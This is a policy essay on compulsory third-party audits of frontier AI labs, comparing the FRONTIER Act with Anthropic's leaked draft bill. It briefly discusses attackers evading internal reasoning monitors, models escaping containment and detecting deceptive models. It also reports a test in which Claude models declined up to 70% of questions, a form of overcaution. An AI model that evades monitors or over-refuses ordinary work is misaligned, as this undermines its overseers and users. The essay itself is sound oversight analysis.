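A stricter rule makes sense for organisations that judge labs. The main US federal proposal, the House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), would bar a large lab from hiring an auditor for its annual compliance audit if either had a financial interest in the other. This would make commercial auditors less attractive to investors, but it would not hurt nonprofits such as METR. It would not stop a lab from recruiting an auditor's best staff, as Anthropic did with Humanloop.

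Toolmakers also need access to interfaces. A rule like Microsoft's 2009 undertaking would require a lab that sells a monitor based on its model's reasoning to offer the same reasoning to competing monitors. Labs would reasonably object that customers could use the reasoning for distillation. As a compromise, a toolmaker could give the lab a small classifier to run on the full reasoning inside the lab's own systems, and the lab would return only a risk score. The score would reveal much less than the reasoning, but the toolmaker would have to trust the lab to run the classifier correctly.

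Requiring a lab to give outside monitors the same access as its own product does not help if the lab keeps its best monitor for internal use. Extending the requirement to internal monitors would close that gap, but attackers might learn how to evade them. Neither the AI Act nor the FRONTIER Act would impose such a requirement, so makers of outside monitors still depend on what labs choose to offer.

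### Two versions of a compulsory audit

Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act in July 2026. In September, LegiScan's *US HB9925* listed it as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee. Bills lapse if they haven't passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027, so the sponsors will probably have to reintroduce it.

The bill sorts developers by size. A large developer, one that has spent at least $1 billion on AI development in three years and earned more than $50 million, would need an outside audit every year to check whether it had followed its own safety framework. A very large developer, one that has spent at least $10 billion and earned more than $5 billion over the same period, would also have to hire a licensed private verifier to judge whether its framework, monitoring and safeguards were good enough, because a lab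 can fully comply with a framework that is too weak.

Verifiers would need a licence from a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. Applicants would have to show that they were independent of the AI industry and explain their methods. Labs would have to give verifiers timely access to unredacted records, staff and systems, or pay up to $1 million for each day they refused. Verifiers would report at least every six months, covering internal use as well as public releases. The government would receive each report at the same time as the lab, which would make it harder for the lab to negotiate softer wording first.

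If a verifier found a serious fault, the lab would have 14 days to explain how it planned to respond. The verifier would then have seven days to judge whether the plan was adequate, and the government would see that opinion within 30 days of the lab receiving the original report. The bill sets no fine for a lab that replies on time but rejects the advice, though the Under Secretary's rules could require some corrections.

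If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the verifier would have to alert the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, and the Secretary could then suspend the model's development, release or internal use. According to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, a provisional order would expire after 45 days and a final one after 90, unless the Secretary made a fresh finding. A lab could seek a quick hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order, and could then challenge it in court.

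In October, Politico published a draft bill that Anthropic had been circulating in Congress. The table compares the bill's main provisions, as described in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (Stanciuc, 2026), with the FRONTIER Act's rules for very large developers.

| | FRONTIER Act | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|
| Who may evaluate | Verifiers with a government licence | Evaluators that register with the Commerce Department |
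| How they qualify | Commerce approves their independence and methods | They certify themselves |
| Who can set standards for them | Commerce, by regulation | Only Congress |
| Who can pay them | The lab, under conflict-of-interest rules that Commerce would write | The lab, if payment doesn't depend on the result |
| Deadline for reporting an imminent risk | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Who can block a model | Commerce, subject to appeal | A federal court, if Commerce persuades it |

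The two bills define catastrophe similarly, and both refer to more than $1 billion in damage, or death or serious injury to more than 50 people. They differ mainly in who decides. Under Anthropic's draft, the court would decide every question without deferring to Commerce or the evaluator, according to Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*. The court would also have to consider how blocking a model would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode noted that the draft doesn't tell the court to consider the harm of leaving the model available. That is a strange omission from a safety bill, even though judges usually weigh the public interest on both sides anyway.

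Anthropic has reason to be wary of officials with broad powers. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on its model Fable, which in practice forced Anthropic to withdraw the model from the public, according to the Institute for Law & AI. The institute concluded that Congress should create a proper legal process for such decisions. The FRONTIER Act would partly do this, since its orders expire, the government bears the burden of proof, and no other federal official could restrict a model on the same grounds. However, the Secretary could issue an order even if the Under Secretary, the official responsible for AI security, disagreed.

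The draft also falls short of what Anthropic itself had proposed. In its Advanced AI Framework of June 2026, Anthropic (2026) suggested exploring licences for evaluators and publishing standards for them. One option would let a government agency act against a lab if its evaluator lacked the time or access to do a proper job. This is a clever rule because a lab that withheld evidence from its evaluator would put its own release at risk.

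Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted in law, and promised to revise the wording that would override state laws. In *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, Mowshowitz (2026) accepted that a draft bill needn't contain a company's ideal policy, but objected to offering Congress such a weak starting point. The draft does improve on the FRONTIER Act in places. Hashim praises its provisions on labs' security, models that escape containment, and the automation of AI research.

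Both bills would override some state laws on frontier AI, which would make mistakes in the federal rules more harmful. The FRONTIER Act would at least let the Under Secretary tighten the standards for verifiers as methods improved, whereas under Anthropic's draft that would take another act of Congress.

### Paying for the audit and publishing it

The FRONTIER Act would let a lab choose among licensed verifiers, and it contains no pooled fund. Licensing could exclude the worst evaluators, but a lab could still hire the most lenient one that qualified, much as factories in Gujarat chose their own auditors. Anthropic's June framework calls this "evaluator shopping" and suggests that agencies rate evaluators on their rigour and randomly assign the best ones to labs, particularly when the stakes are high. It also suggests government or pooled funding.

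A levy would be easy to collect because the FRONTIER Act already makes large labs pay the government a registration fee. A lab that only just qualifies as very large spends about $3.3 billion a year on AI development, so a 1% levy would raise around $33 million a year from it, almost half of what METR raised in its 2026 fundraising drive. The levy would raise labs' costs slightly, but the greater danger is the labs' political influence, because they would want seats on the body that spent the money and could argue convincingly that nobody else understood the work as well.

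Under the FRONTIER Act, the lab, not the verifier, would publish the report. It would have 30 days to publish a redacted version. It could redact only to protect trade secrets, security, safety mechanisms, public safety or privacy, and would have to describe and justify each redaction. Certain federal and state law officers could ask for a review of an overbroad redaction, and the Under Secretary would have to decide within 30 days. The bill doesn't give verifiers this right, so a verifier that objected to a redaction would have to persuade one of those officers to ask for a review.

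Anthropic's framework is better on this point. The evaluator would publish its own review and comment on whether the lab's redactions were appropriate. The evaluator would have to keep confidential information secret but could otherwise publish its concerns, including any about how the lab behaved during the review. Combining this rule with the FRONTIER Act's appeal procedure would protect an evaluator better than either does alone. Disputes would remain over what counts as confidential, which in Anthropic's framework includes a model's cost and size.

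Many useful evaluators will never hold a licence. An academic who finds a dangerous flaw through an ordinary account may worry that the lab will close the account or sue. Signatories to the EU's code of practice promise not to retaliate against independent external evaluators for testing a model or publishing what they find. The evaluators must not deliberately disrupt the service, access users' confidential data, endanger the public or use their findings as a threat. Labs can ask them to follow a disclosure procedure, but it normally can't delay publication by more than 30 business days.

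That promise is a sensible compromise. It gives a lab about six weeks to repair a flaw and sets a date after which the lab can't object to the researcher publishing. But it may not cover researchers whom a lab has never accepted as evaluators, and it doesn't bind labs that haven't signed the code. The FRONTIER Act would protect licensed verifiers from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophes involving models they had assessed, but it offers academics no similar protection.

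Employees need protection too, since they often know where an evaluator should look. Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* reports that the June discussion draft that preceded the FRONTIER Act would have protected AI whistleblowers. The official summary of the July bill lists no such protection, which is surprising because the bill relies so heavily on what verifiers can find out.

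### Government evaluators, private verifiers and the labs' own body

Britain's AI Security Institute doesn't need fees from labs, but its access to unreleased models depends on their agreement. Anthropic's reported decision to withhold Mythos 5.1 from the institute shows how easily that access can be lost. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, also works with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind on a voluntary basis, Broadband Breakfast reported. Giving either body a right of access like the Commission's would solve this problem, but labs would become more guarded in informal dealings with its staff.

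Money is a further constraint. The June discussion draft would have given CAISI $300 million over three years, or $100 million a year, which is half of what Anthropic alone expects to invest in its evaluation partnership with Accenture. A government body with this budget might do better to check private evaluators' work than to replace them. The FRONTIER Act would let the Under Secretary order extra assessments for this purpose.

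Supporters of licensing private verifiers think the verifiers could keep up with AI better than a statute can. King, a research fellow at the Foundation for American Innovation, praises the FRONTIER Act for licensing verifiers instead of writing detailed technical standards into law. Fathom, an organisation that promotes independent verification, hopes the bill will create a competitive market. Each verifier would propose its own tests, so a better method could spread without Congress having to change the law. But the official who issues the licences would still have to judge which methods were good enough.

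The bill would also require verifiers to decide whether a lab's safeguards are enough for a model's expected benefits to outweigh its catastrophic risks. A biologist can estimate whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, but whether faster drug discovery justifies that risk is a political judgement, and a private firm hired by the lab is a strange choice to make it.

Brundage's institute, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), has concentrated on making audits easier to interpret. Brundage and colleagues proposed four assurance levels. The lowest is an audit over a limited period, and the highest is continuous verification that should work even if the lab is trying to deceive the auditor. These levels would help an insurer compare two labs that both advertise clean audits, one based on two weeks of testing and the other on a year inside the company. The higher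 levels require methods that don't yet exist, so a law that demanded them immediately would lead to delays or inflated claims.

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning an AI safety standards body without government oversight, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. They hope to launch it by the end of 2026 or in early 2027. The labs know more than anyone about how frontier models fail, and a private body could agree on a common test much faster than a regulator.

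Similar bodies have worked elsewhere. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, American nuclear companies set up an institute through which their experts inspect one another's plants, and it has a good reputation. But those companies also answer to a government regulator that can shut a plant down. Without a comparable regulator, a member of the labs' body could ignore a standard it disliked, or leave. The labs would also write the tests they had to pass. Their body could still give evaluators useful methods, provided outsiders could reject tests they thought too easy.

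### When rivals test each other

Unlike most evaluators, a rival lab has expert staff, plenty of computing power and a commercial reason to look hard for faults. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic each ran its own safety tests on the other's public models with some safeguards relaxed.

The results did not always favor the lab doing the testing. Anthropic found that OpenAI's o3 behaved at least as well as Anthropic's own models on most measures, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 were more willing to help with simulated misuse. OpenAI found that Claude models declined to answer as many as 70% of questions in one set of tests designed to provoke false statements. OpenAI's own reasoning models answered more often but made more mistakes. Neither lab tested the other's unreleased models, training or internal safeguards.

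The labs later came close to a formal agreement, according to The Information's *OpenAI and Anthropic Neared Deal to Stress-Test Each Other’s AI*. *OpenAI and Anthropic Almost Agreed to Test Each Other's AI* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that they got as far as drawing up contracts, then abandoned the deal for unknown reasons. Ehsan suggests several obstacles. A tester learns where its competitor's model is weak and could use that model's answers for distillation. A lab that releases a model after a rival's written warning also creates evidence for anyone who later sues it, a risk it can avoid by staying out of the arrangement. A rule that applied to every lab would remove this advantage of staying out.

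Even in a compulsory exchange, labs might soften their reports to avoid retaliation. If Anthropic published a devastating report about GPT, OpenAI could publish one about Claude the next day. Ehsan also warns that two dominant labs could certify each other in a way that kept smaller competitors out without making anyone much safer.

A neutral evaluator could preserve most of the benefits of testing by rivals. OpenAI could give its hardest tests to METR, which would run them on Claude and publish the results, and Anthropic could do the same for GPT. Neither lab would need access to the other's unreleased model, and METR would get tests that it couldn't afford to develop. But the labs would still have to agree to give METR access to their models, so testing by rivals works better as a supplement to a right of access than as a substitute for one.

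### Would mandates create a captive audit industry?

A company that must buy an audit, and gains nothing from a strict one, will look for a cheap and easy one. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI made this criticism of Anthropic's draft, in which evaluators certify themselves. According to Hashim, Bullock predicted that evaluators would compete to offer "the least bothersome audits available at the lowest possible price point".

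The FRONTIER Act would partly address this by putting a verifier's licence at risk if a model it had verified turned out to have inadequate safeguards. The verifier would be exempt if it had identified the problem and recommended a suitable remedy, and the lab had failed to act. This would give verifiers a strong reason to write down their doubts. But the penalty depends on someone discovering the failure, and the bill removes another source of pressure by shielding verifiers from lawsuits. An injured person could sue only for wilful misconduct that caused death or serious injury, and would need clear and convincing evidence. Without this protection, small evaluators might be unable to buy insurance. A narrower protection that also let people sue over gross negligence would keep more of the pressure on verifiers.

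Licensing could also favour large consultancies. If meeting the rules on security, reporting and conflicts of interest cost $2 million a year, that would be 40% of revenue for an evaluator that brings in $5 million, but a negligible share for Accenture. The bill lets a licensed verifier subcontract specialised work, so a small team of biologists could take part without running a whole assessment. But subcontractors must meet the same conflict and confidentiality rules, and they would depend on the larger firm for work.

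Defenders of the bill can fairly reply that big consultancies are entering the field anyway. Anthropic chose Accenture even though no law required an audit. Strict licensing might even hold such firms back, because a firm that earns money by helping clients adopt Claude would struggle to show that it was independent of the AI industry, whereas under Anthropic's draft it could certify itself. The June framework's proposal to fund new evaluators would help smaller organisations more directly.

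Some critics worry more about whether anyone can do the audits well than about who does them. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) argued that the audits and severe-risk evaluations in OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework rely on methods that don't yet exist. This is a good reason to start with simpler questions, such as whether a lab ran the tests it promised or whether a monitor was switched on. An auditor can already check these without knowing how to detect a deceptive model.

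Audits also cost labs money, but the bill's spending thresholds exempt small developers, as Rep. Jay Obernolte's office argues in reply to complaints about red tape. A lab that has spent $10 billion on AI in three years can afford a serious audit.

The timetable is also a problem, because very large labs would have one year to hire a verifier, starting when the government licensed the first one with room for a client. If the government licensed nobody, the duty would never begin. If it licensed only one, every very large lab might have to use the same firm. That firm could charge what it liked and would be hard to punish, since taking away its licence would stop all the assessments. Congress could avoid both problems by setting a fixed starting date and letting government evaluators do the work until at least three private verifiers had licences.
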